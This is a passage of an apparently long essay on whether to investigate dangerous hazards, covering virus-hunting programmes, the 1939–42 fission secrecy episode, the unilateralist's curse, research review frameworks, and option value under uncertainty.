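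The United States kept paying for virus hunting after PREDICT. In October 2021, two months before Esvelt testified, USAID announced DEEP VZN, a $125 million project to find unknown viruses with pandemic potential. It ended the project in 2023, well short of the planned five years. Aatresh and Lipsitch note that safety or security concerns have been used to justify ending large prospecting projects that were already funded. In a request posted on Vote Smart's website, House Republicans also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the value of virus-hunting programmes for preventing pandemics was "uncertain".

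In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, due within 120 days. He also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries that he considered hostile or too lax in overseeing research. The order was mainly about experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, so it did not directly address Esvelt's worry that scientists might find a dangerous virus in nature and publish the evidence.

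GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that scientists who modified potential pandemic pathogens had learned how these pathogens infect people and cause disease. But more than a decade after the 2014 pause, it found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines. Outsiders also could not easily check how officials were judging the risks, and GAO wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces them.

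*A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) proposes a way for officials to decide without estimating everything. Non-specialist reviewers would answer six yes-or-no questions about a project's greatest possible benefit. They would accept more risk for research on pathogens that already threaten people, and less for those that are unlikely to evolve naturally. This would favour work on known diseases such as Marburg over testing an obscure bat virus. Its weakness is that an obscure virus may be the next to spill over, which is why people began searching for them.

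### Data that would narrow the range

Data on accidents should be the easiest to improve. Laboratories and field teams could report every accidental exposure, along with how many samples they handled and what precautions they took. Researchers could then calculate an accident rate, which they cannot do from a list of famous accidents. Williams and colleagues prioritize better monitoring for this reason.

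The benefits would be easier to judge if virus hunters published predictions that others could check. They could rank groups of viruses by how likely they are to spill over, without naming a particular virus as a pandemic threat, and then compare the ranking with what happened. The investigations that Gurley and Plowright recommend would provide the data on what happened. Researchers could also track how often anybody funds a vaccine for a newly found virus and how far its development gets. The record so far suggests that funding is unlikely.

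A few more decades without an attack would not help much in estimating the risk of misuse, just as the lack of known misuse after the four disputed experiments does not rule out a small risk. Researchers could at least make surveys shorter, recruit virus hunters as well as their critics, and publish each person's answers so that readers could see whether one or two people skewed the average. They could separately estimate how many people can make a virus from its genome, which is easier to study than those people's intentions.

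Officials may not always need to estimate the risk of misuse before rejecting a project. They could first compare its benefits with the harm from accidents alone, and reject it if accidents would kill more people than the project would save.

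## Whether an inquiry can be kept private, and who should decide

If the danger comes from people who watch an inquiry or read its findings, the obvious remedy is to investigate in private. How well this works depends on the chance of a leak. Between 1939 and 1942, some physicists tried to keep their work on nuclear fission secret and learned how hard that chance is to control.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

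Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about secrecy years before there was much to hide. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. In 1933 Szilard thought that if a neutron could make an atom give off two more particles, an extremely powerful chain reaction might follow. Two years later he proposed that physicists share results in this area only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and the idea of keeping science secret was foreign to them.

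In December 1938 researchers discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many new neutrons each fission released. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep research on this question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was unlikely.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris. He explained that fission might make bombs possible, that physicists might need to stop publishing on it, and that he would cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris team published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

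The Columbia group had found the same thing. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised to support the plan. Niels Bohr, the leading Danish physicist, went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could build such a bomb or keep the important results secret.

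Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might not get the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken news report had convinced them that Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. (The true average is about 2.5.)

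According to Weart, this paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Some of them alerted the British and German governments, which began to support research. It was already common knowledge in 1939 that an atomic bomb had come closer, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), so the French had not given away the idea. But their estimate made the idea seem worth government funding. Researchers who plan to publish because a danger is already public should therefore ask whether their result would make the danger more believable.

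### What secrecy gained

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish fission research. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon seemed the only practical choice. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

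German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption later that year and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the Germans might have trusted their own measurement over Fermi's. But a published figure would at least have given them a reason to repeat the experiment.

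Secrecy also misled friendly scientists. The French scientists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead. The 1939 plan might have prevented this by letting friendly laboratories exchange unpublished results.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which proved to be the easiest route to a bomb. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and the protests helped his case. Within weeks his committee controlled everything Americans published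 on fission. It approved harmless papers and showed sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates.

Glenn Seaborg's team sent letters to the *Physical Review* when they discovered plutonium that December, but the details were not published until after the war (Bernstein, *Secrets*). APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that the army wanted to release whatever wartime research it safely could.

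Breit's committee is good evidence that scientists can censor themselves, since the government took no part in it. But it had unusual advantages, because Hitler's armies were overrunning France and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Researchers who can post their own papers online would be much harder to silence.

### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

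Flerov's own discovery had met the same silence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, cites a similar account from Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet programme's leader. In that account, the lack of any American response to the 1940 paper on the discovery was a sign of a secret project.

The silence was informative because physicists had been publishing so much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Flerov initially put the chance of a secret American programme at 20%. If the journals had a 90% chance of going quiet with a programme and a 5% chance without one, their silence should raise his estimate to 82%. If fission had been an obscure subject with a 50% chance of disappearing from the journals even without a programme, his estimate should rise to only 31%. The secrecy Szilard proposed in 1935 would have been much harder to notice than Breit's censorship in 1940, because few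 people would have missed the papers.

Anyone could see that the Americans were withholding scientific results. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, explained that its purpose was to keep useful data from enemies, and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Flerov inferred enough from the secrecy to recommend a weapons programme, although he learned nothing about the results on carbon or plutonium.

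His letter may not have made much difference, since it probably reinforced what Stalin's officials already knew. Carnegie Corporation (1995), discussing the work of the historian David Holloway, dates Soviet researchers' awareness of the American and German programmes to a 1940 *New York Times* article, and adds that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* also connects the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that began to arrive in 1941. The spy Klaus Fuchs later gave the Soviets technical secrets, including the implosion method of setting off a bomb, so the censorship of journals did not keep even the findings private for long.

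Flerov's inference is still a warning that rivals are likely to notice when a team suddenly stops publishing on a dangerous subject. The team can make its silence less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work on the same subject, or by deciding what to withhold before outsiders begin to follow the research.

### When any team can publish

Secrecy failed in 1939 because one team could end it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this kind of problem in general. Well-meaning people take a risky step too often when any one of them can take it alone, a pattern the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

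Suppose ten independent teams have the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If each of *N* teams has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* still at 10%, that chance is 41% for five teams and 88% for twenty. To get the risk for ten teams down to 10%, each would have to make the mistake only about 1% of the time.

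This can happen even if no team is reckless or biased and their average judgement is excellent, because the most optimistic team decides for everyone. The calculation assumes that the teams err independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and were always wrong together, the risk would be only 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should be less willing to do so, and they suggest several ways to achieve this. The most natural is for these people to share evidence and reasoning until they all agree. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after talking. If they disagree about whether to release information, sharing it among themselves may itself cause the harm.

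A team can also correct its judgement without talking to anyone, by asking how good publication is likely to be given that every other team has decided against it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the true value of publishing varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the teams' errors. If only one team is able to publish, it should do so whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. If there are two teams, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do such calculations in practice.

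Their simplest suggestion is that people keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. A team could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards publishing, though not that person's own errors. If the ten teams voted and publishing required six votes, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

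A vote among the main laboratories in April 1939 would probably have delayed the French paper, because most of them had agreed to wait. Szilard would probably have lost such a vote in January, and he changed the outcome by arguing with colleagues who thought he was wrong. This suggests that a rule of deferring to the majority is dangerous if it also discourages dissenters from speaking.

### The danger of silencing warnings

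Bostrom and colleagues consider the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them. If he had deferred to them, the public might not have found out. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not clear from history that more conformity would have been beneficial. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse would have helped correct this.

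*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people are still too deferential. Dissenters risk losing their friends, funding or freedom, and a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that its harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The French paper is a good counterexample. Joliot-Curie's team meant no harm and thought a bomb was probably many years away, but their decision to publish it helped start official research in two countries that were soon at war.

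Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rule letting any one person block publication has the same defect in reverse. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Such a rule might prevent a public warning like the one about mirror life.

One reader of the forum post suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is sensible when people can discuss a danger without spreading it. Szilard could tell colleagues that publishing was dangerous without giving them the number of neutrons per fission. A scientist who thinks an experiment is unsafe should be free to tell the people running it, even if she should not decide alone to publish the details.

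Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that existing institutions often deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because later trials will look for them. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong's example is the experiments that made flu viruses more transmissible. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. This is a good argument for special review of a few kinds of work, but not for making all scientists more deferential.

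### Reviewing research before it begins

Breit's committee saw a paper only after the discovery it reported. Reviewing the plan for an experiment beforehand could change or stop the experiment, so there would be no dangerous finding to keep secret.

Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers anticipate a hazard before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. To help researchers anticipate hazards, they compare a weapon to a puzzle. A finding is most dangerous when it supplies the hardest piece, and less dangerous when many other pieces are still missing. They also advise researchers to consider how cheap the necessary techniques may become, and usually to treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution. For disclosure, they suggest options between publishing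 everything and publishing nothing, such as vetting who gets access to the data.

This advice is useful, but Lewis and colleagues do not say who should decide. A researcher could follow all of it without telling anyone her plan. But she would be judging her own project, and other teams might judge the same idea differently, so the unilateralist's curse would remain.

Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that scientists should consult other experts earlier. Scientists usually hide their plans for fear that a rival will publish first, so nobody can suggest a safer experiment until it is too late. Esvelt's example is the team that built horsepox from manufactured DNA. If colleagues had known of the plan, they could have suggested testing the virus as a vaccine without publishing where it came from, or demonstrating the technique on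 a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative.

Esvelt prefers complete openness for some research. He and his colleagues consulted experts before publishing their plans for gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population. The experts agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse. A gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by another gene drive. For plans to build viruses that can infect mammalian cells, Esvelt suggests confidential review by experts from several fields who have no conflicts of interest. Funders or national boards could organise this. He thinks some ideas may be too dangerous to share publicly in any form.

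RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* has the most detailed procedure. Researchers usually need less than half an hour to complete Part I of its form, which they submit with their proposal. If they answer that the project is unlikely to create an information hazard and their managers agree, they can skip most of the remaining questions. Otherwise they describe the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and the benefits of the work. Part II, for projects already under way, has sixteen more detailed questions.

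The answers produce a score from 1 to 5 for how likely harm is and another for how severe it would be. A 25-square matrix uses these scores to place the project in one of four risk groups. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity is an intermediate risk, so the researchers may continue but should publish without the hazardous details. In the next higher risk group, they would share results only with people who need them.

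RAND acknowledges that the matrix works badly for rare disasters. It may give a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk the same likelihood score. If each disaster would kill ten million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 and 100,000 respectively. RAND advises reviewers to calculate expected harm more directly in such cases, but this requires the probabilities that experts find hardest to estimate.

| Proposal | When review happens | Who sees the plan | Whether the review spreads the idea |
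|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Before the work where possible | Not specified | Depends on whom the researchers consult |
| Esvelt, open review | Before the experiments | Anyone | Yes, deliberately |
| Esvelt, confidential review | Before the experiments | Selected experts | Only to the reviewers, unless one leaks it |
| RAND framework | Before approval, early in the project and at the end | Managers and sometimes other experts | To a small group, and through written records |

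Confidential review can still do harm, because reviewers may leak what they read. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a plan has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous idea if nobody reviews it, and that each reviewer has a 0.5% chance of leaking the idea. Five reviewers who prevented half of the releases would reduce the total risk to about 7%. Fifty reviewers who prevented 80% of the releases would raise it to about 24%, because there would be a 22% chance that at least one of them leaked the idea. A small panel may therefore be safer than a large one, even if the large one has better judgement.

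The paperwork can also be a hazard, because the RAND form asks researchers to describe how somebody might misuse their work, and a complete set of answers would interest an adversary. Esvelt's proposal for screening DNA orders shows one way to limit this risk. Experts would add dangerous sequences to a hidden database without seeing one another's additions, and companies would check orders against it in encrypted form. But this only works for exact comparisons, so it wouldn't work for research plans, which a reviewer has to understand in order to judge.

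There is little evidence that any of these procedures prevents harm. Lewis and colleagues base their advice on cases that went badly without it, and Esvelt proposes trials in a few fields. RAND tested its questions in a tabletop exercise and in practice runs on its own projects, which can show that researchers are able to complete the forms but not that the forms catch dangerous work. According to the framework, the US biosecurity advisory board said that earlier federal policies captured only a small fraction of the relevant research. A better test would be to give reviewers a mix of dangerous and ordinary old proposals, without telling them the results, and see which they flag.

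Even a good review can prevent harm only from the projects it covers. RAND's managers make the final decision about RAND's research, but another institution could approve a project they rejected. If ten institutions each had a review board with a 10% chance of wrongly approving the same dangerous plan, the chance that at least one would approve it would be the same 65% as before. Funders and journals are better placed to prevent this because one of their decisions can apply to many teams. National laws cover still more teams, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse can reappear between countries, since the most permissive country may allow what the others forbid.

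## Whether learning before acting is still good advice

A review board that cannot tell whether a study would do more good than harm may ask for more research before it decides, and most people would think this sensible. In Pettigrew's everyday example, someone about to walk to the shops should check the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella, provided that checking doesn't take too long. Learning first seems even more sensible when a mistake would be permanent, and economists have explained why.

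### Why it can pay to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year considered decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a wilderness. A planner who builds now cannot restore the land if she later learns that a valuable plant grew there, but if she waits, she can still build. When she expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call *option value*. Some call it *quasi-option value* because Burton Weisbrod had used "option value" for a different idea in 1964. *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) explains that Arrow and Fisher's idea, unlike Weisbrod's, does not depend on people's dislike of risk.

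In an invented case, a health agency can sell its only vaccine factory, which it could not replace in time for an outbreak. Selling would save $20 million over the next five years and $80 million over the following five, when the old machinery will need replacing. There is a 10% chance of an outbreak in the second five years, which would cost the country $1,000 million without the factory and $400 million with it. If the agency waits, it can do a free study that will show for certain, before the second five years begin, whether the outbreak is coming.

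| Policy (results in $ million) | No outbreak (90%) | Outbreak (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | +100 | −900 | 0 |
| Wait, then sell without a study | +80 | −920 | −20 |
| Keep the factory in both periods | 0 | −400 | −40 |
| Wait, study, then choose | +80 | −400 | +32 |

The agency should sell the factory now if it cannot do the study. Otherwise, it should wait, because the study will let it keep the factory if an outbreak is coming and sell it if not.

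In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) define option value as the gain from learning for someone who has kept the choice open. Here that gain is $52 million, the difference between +32 and −20. The agency gives up $20 million of savings to get it, so it ends up $32 million ahead of selling now. That $32 million is the value of information, which is never larger than option value because it subtracts what the agency could have gained by not waiting.

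Fisher and Hanemann also work through a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn found by a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major virus diseases, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. The example assumes only a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit. Expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. But the option value was $328 million, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would have developed the land for any immediate gain, however small.

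They prove that the prospect of learning favours waiting only where the choice is between developing everything and developing nothing. Even there, waiting has no extra value unless it brings knowledge. Fisher (1997) makes this point in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, after showing that the same mathematics describes a firm deciding whether to delay an investment. Under OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, analysts likewise add option value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

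### When studying the danger changes it

Researchers can study a wild grass without changing how useful it is to farmers. Fisher and Hanemann's calculation depends on this, since they use the same probabilities whether or not the planner will learn anything. Their proof that option value is never negative has the same structure as Good's, so it also requires act-state independence.

In the factory example, the assumption is reasonable if the virus is natural. But the virus might exist only if somebody makes it, and the agency's study might give that person the idea. If the agency doesn't do the study, the chance of an outbreak stays at 10% and selling now is still worth nothing on average. The next table shows what happens if the study raises the chance of an outbreak but still gives the agency a reliable warning.

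| Chance of an outbreak if the agency does the study | Average result of waiting and studying | Option value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$32 million | $52 million |
| 15% | +$8 million | $28 million |
| 20% | −$16 million | $4 million |
| 25% | −$40 million | −$20 million |

Waiting to learn is no longer worthwhile once the study raises the chance of an outbreak to about 17%. Between 17% and 21%, the study would still help an agency that had to keep the factory open for some other reason, but it would not justify keeping it open. Above 21%, the study does harm even if the agency has to wait anyway, and option value, which is supposed never to be negative, falls below zero.

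These limits depend on how much the agency can do with a warning. If the factory could cut the cost of an outbreak to $100 million instead of $400 million, waiting to learn would be worthwhile unless the study raised the chance of an outbreak above 44%.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops the land, and they call this assumption very important. They think it is reasonable because people find out what a species is good for by doing research on it, not by developing its habitat. In other cases, people can learn only by acting. A mining company may have to dig to find out how much ore there is. If the health agency had to close the factory to find out how well the country would manage without it, waiting would cost $20 million and the agency would learn nothing from it.

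Some research on hazards has both problems. The H5N1 teams had to make the dangerous strains to get their answer, and they couldn't take the answer back once they had published it.

An inquiry can therefore itself be irreversible. When it is, option value is a reason to postpone the study, perhaps until a more secure laboratory is ready or a vaccine exists. Someone thinking of studying a dangerous subject may have to choose between learning more and keeping their options open, though people often give the two as a single piece of advice.

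### Learning when one is clueless

The philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote in 2016 about *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. The difficult cases have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A grant to train virologists, for example, might prevent outbreaks for decades, or it might train someone who later starts one. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill recommends learning more and keeping options open when the long-run future is this uncertain, which is much the same advice Arrow and Fisher gave for an easier problem.

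Good's theorem supports learning before acting for someone who has a single probability for each possibility, but a clueless person may not have such probabilities. Philosophers often represent her beliefs with a set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities.

Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's guarantee can fail for such a person even when nobody else is involved. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. She knows that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but has no idea how many of each are in either urn. Somebody will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. She can take a bet that wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. However many black marbles one urn has, the other has the rest, so the chance of black is exactly 50%. The bet is worth $1 on average, so she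 should take it.

Before betting, she can find out for free which urn the coin toss selected. Whichever urn it is, the chance of black could then be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bet could be worth anything from −$1 to $3. If she is cautious and always judges an option by the lowest expected value that any of her probabilities gives it, she will refuse the bet and get nothing. Since she can work this out beforehand, she would pay up to $1 not to be told.

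Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White thinks they are all in urn Y. If Mrs Black could decide alone, she would want to know which urn it was, because she would bet on X but not on Y and could expect $1.50 instead of $1. Mr White would also want to know, because he would bet on Y but not on X. But they would disagree about what to do with the answer, and if the committee always plays safe, it will never bet after hearing it. So both would rather the committee did not find out.

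A health agency could be in a similar position. Suppose a region has twenty viruses, ten in bats and ten in rodents, and the agency knows that an existing drug works against ten of the twenty, but not which ten. If an outbreak is equally likely to come from any of the viruses, the drug has a 50% chance of working, and the agency may think it worth ordering. If the agency then learns that the next outbreak will come from bats, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, and a very cautious agency might cancel the order.

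For decisions with imprecise probabilities, Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule than judging every option by its worst case. This rule excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability in the set. Under it, the person may bet or not bet after hearing which urn it is. She cannot predict which she will do, so even by Mrs Black's probabilities, the result of finding out could average anywhere from −$0.50 to $1.50. That range includes the $1 she would expect if she did not find out, so the rule permits her either to find out or not.

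They prove that this rule never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. Good's theorem implies that each committee member would do at least as well by learning if she could act on the answer as she liked, and the rule always permits her favourite act. But the rule sometimes permits a person to pay to avoid free evidence, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

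A clueless person may therefore still investigate, but she cannot use Good's theorem to show that she ought to. This setback is limited, because the known problem cases all seem to involve evidence that makes a precise probability vague, and much research instead makes vague probabilities more precise. She would also lose nothing by asking if she could commit to taking the bet whichever urn she heard about.

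Being unaware of a possibility can be worse than having a vague probability for it. *The value of information under unawareness* examines a person who has correct probabilities for the events she is aware of and understands her options and their payoffs. Information can still make her worse off because she may misinterpret it. For example, an agency might see no new cases from a province and cancel its precautions there, unaware that the province's clinics had stopped reporting.

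### Choosing questions that help only defenders

People who accept these objections can keep much of the old advice if they choose their questions carefully. A study of how well air filters work in classrooms, or of how quickly a factory can switch from one vaccine to another, would help an attacker very little. In the break-even condition, *d* is close to zero for such a study, so it is worthwhile even if it averts only a little harm.

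The health agency could watch hospitals for early cases instead of studying the virus. Suppose this would warn it of half the outbreaks in time, with no false alarms, and would give nobody ideas. Waiting would then be worth $6 million more than selling now, compared with $32 million more for the full study if that were harmless. Half the warnings bring less than a fifth of the gain because the agency gives up the same $20 million of savings by waiting. Watching hospitals is still the better choice if the full study would raise the chance of an outbreak above about 15%.

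One difficulty is that few answers help only defenders. If a new test detects thirty viruses, an attacker who reads about it learns to choose a virus the test misses. Another difficulty is that someone has to sort the safe questions from the dangerous ones, and the list of dangerous ones, like a completed RAND form, would interest an adversary.

Both difficulties can be managed. The answers can be of some use to attackers as long as they are much more useful to defenders, and a small panel can sort the questions confidentially, as Esvelt proposed for some experiments.

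More worryingly, the dangerous questions may be the important ones. If every careful scientist avoids them, nobody will know the answers when a hazard arises on its own. In the factory example, forgoing a study of a natural virus costs $32 million on average if the chance of an outbreak is 10%, and $56 million if it is 30%. A rule against dangerous questions should therefore be weaker for a disease like Marburg, which already infects people, than for a virus that would exist only if somebody built it.

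### Protection that works against many hazards

A defender may be able to protect people without finding out which hazard is coming. Clean air helps against any airborne virus, and protective clothing helps doctors whatever their patients have. A defender who hasn't identified the worst threat can't reveal it to an adversary.

Suppose that air filters for public buildings cost $25 million and halve the cost of an outbreak, whether or not the country has its vaccine factory. The agency could install them and sell the factory now, without studying the virus, for an average gain of $25 million. That is nearly as much as the harmless study would bring.

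The filters also make the study less valuable. With filters in place, waiting and studying raises the average gain only from $25 million to $27 million. Even if the study raised the chance of an outbreak only from 10% to 11%, the agency would do better without it. An agency that worries about the side effects of research therefore has good reason to pay for general protection first and then decide what it still needs to learn.

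This works only if the protection is effective. If the filters cut the cost of an outbreak by a tenth instead of a half, the agency would lose $15 million on average by installing them and selling the factory. The agency needs evidence about filters to know which is true, but it can look for that evidence fairly safely. So general protection changes what defenders need to learn about, but they still need to learn.

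A stronger objection is that general protection leaves gaps. Filters don't stop diseases carried by mosquitoes, and seemingly general defences often come from studying something specific. If scientists had worked only on filters and protective clothing instead of SARS and MERS, they would have had less to build on when they needed a coronavirus vaccine in 2020, and the pandemic would still have come. The case for putting general protection first is strongest for engineered threats that nobody has yet named, because studying a specific one could reveal the most to attackers. For known natural diseases, defenders should usually pursue both general protection and specific research.

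### Whether research removes cluelessness

Choosing safe questions and building general protection both require some idea of what is likely to do good. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, doubts that people trying to do what is best for everyone have any such idea. Many of the futures that matter have never occurred to us, and our hunches about a strategy's overall effects do not account for them precisely enough. DiGiovanni sets out a version of expected value that includes these futures and argues that we cannot use it to compare strategies.

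If that is right, it applies to research too. A project meant to reduce our cluelessness uses money that might have gone to something urgent, draws attention to some dangers and away from others, and trains people whose later careers nobody can foresee. Even if it answers its own question very well, its funders will have no better idea whether funding it was good for the world in the long run.

We don't know that the unknown effects of research on dangerous viruses cancel out. We have several reasons for hope and several for fear, and nothing guarantees that they balance exactly. The common reply that unknown effects cancel out, since we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, is more convincing when we know nothing either way, as with the chance that a trip to the shops will delay a stranger and so affect whom he marries.

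The history of science is a better reply. People who studied diseases over the past two centuries could not foresee most of what would follow from their work, yet it has saved an enormous number of lives. A sceptic can answer that this record covers only two centuries, whereas an impartial altruist also has to consider the very distant future, which may depend on quite different things. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that research is best for the whole future. But a health agency has to protect a particular population over the next few decades, and two centuries of experience are good evidence for that purpose.

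The sceptical view also treats all side effects as equally obscure, but the main side effect of studying a hazard, that somebody may read the study and misuse it, is fairly easy to foresee. Defenders can roughly estimate that risk and reduce it. They should not ignore it just because they are clueless about what will happen in a thousand years.

Declining to investigate does not avoid cluelessness either, because doing nothing also has unforeseeable effects. A natural virus, for example, may spread to people whether or not anyone has studied it. If the health agency refuses to do the study because it cannot judge the long-run consequences, it will still have to decide whether to sell the factory.
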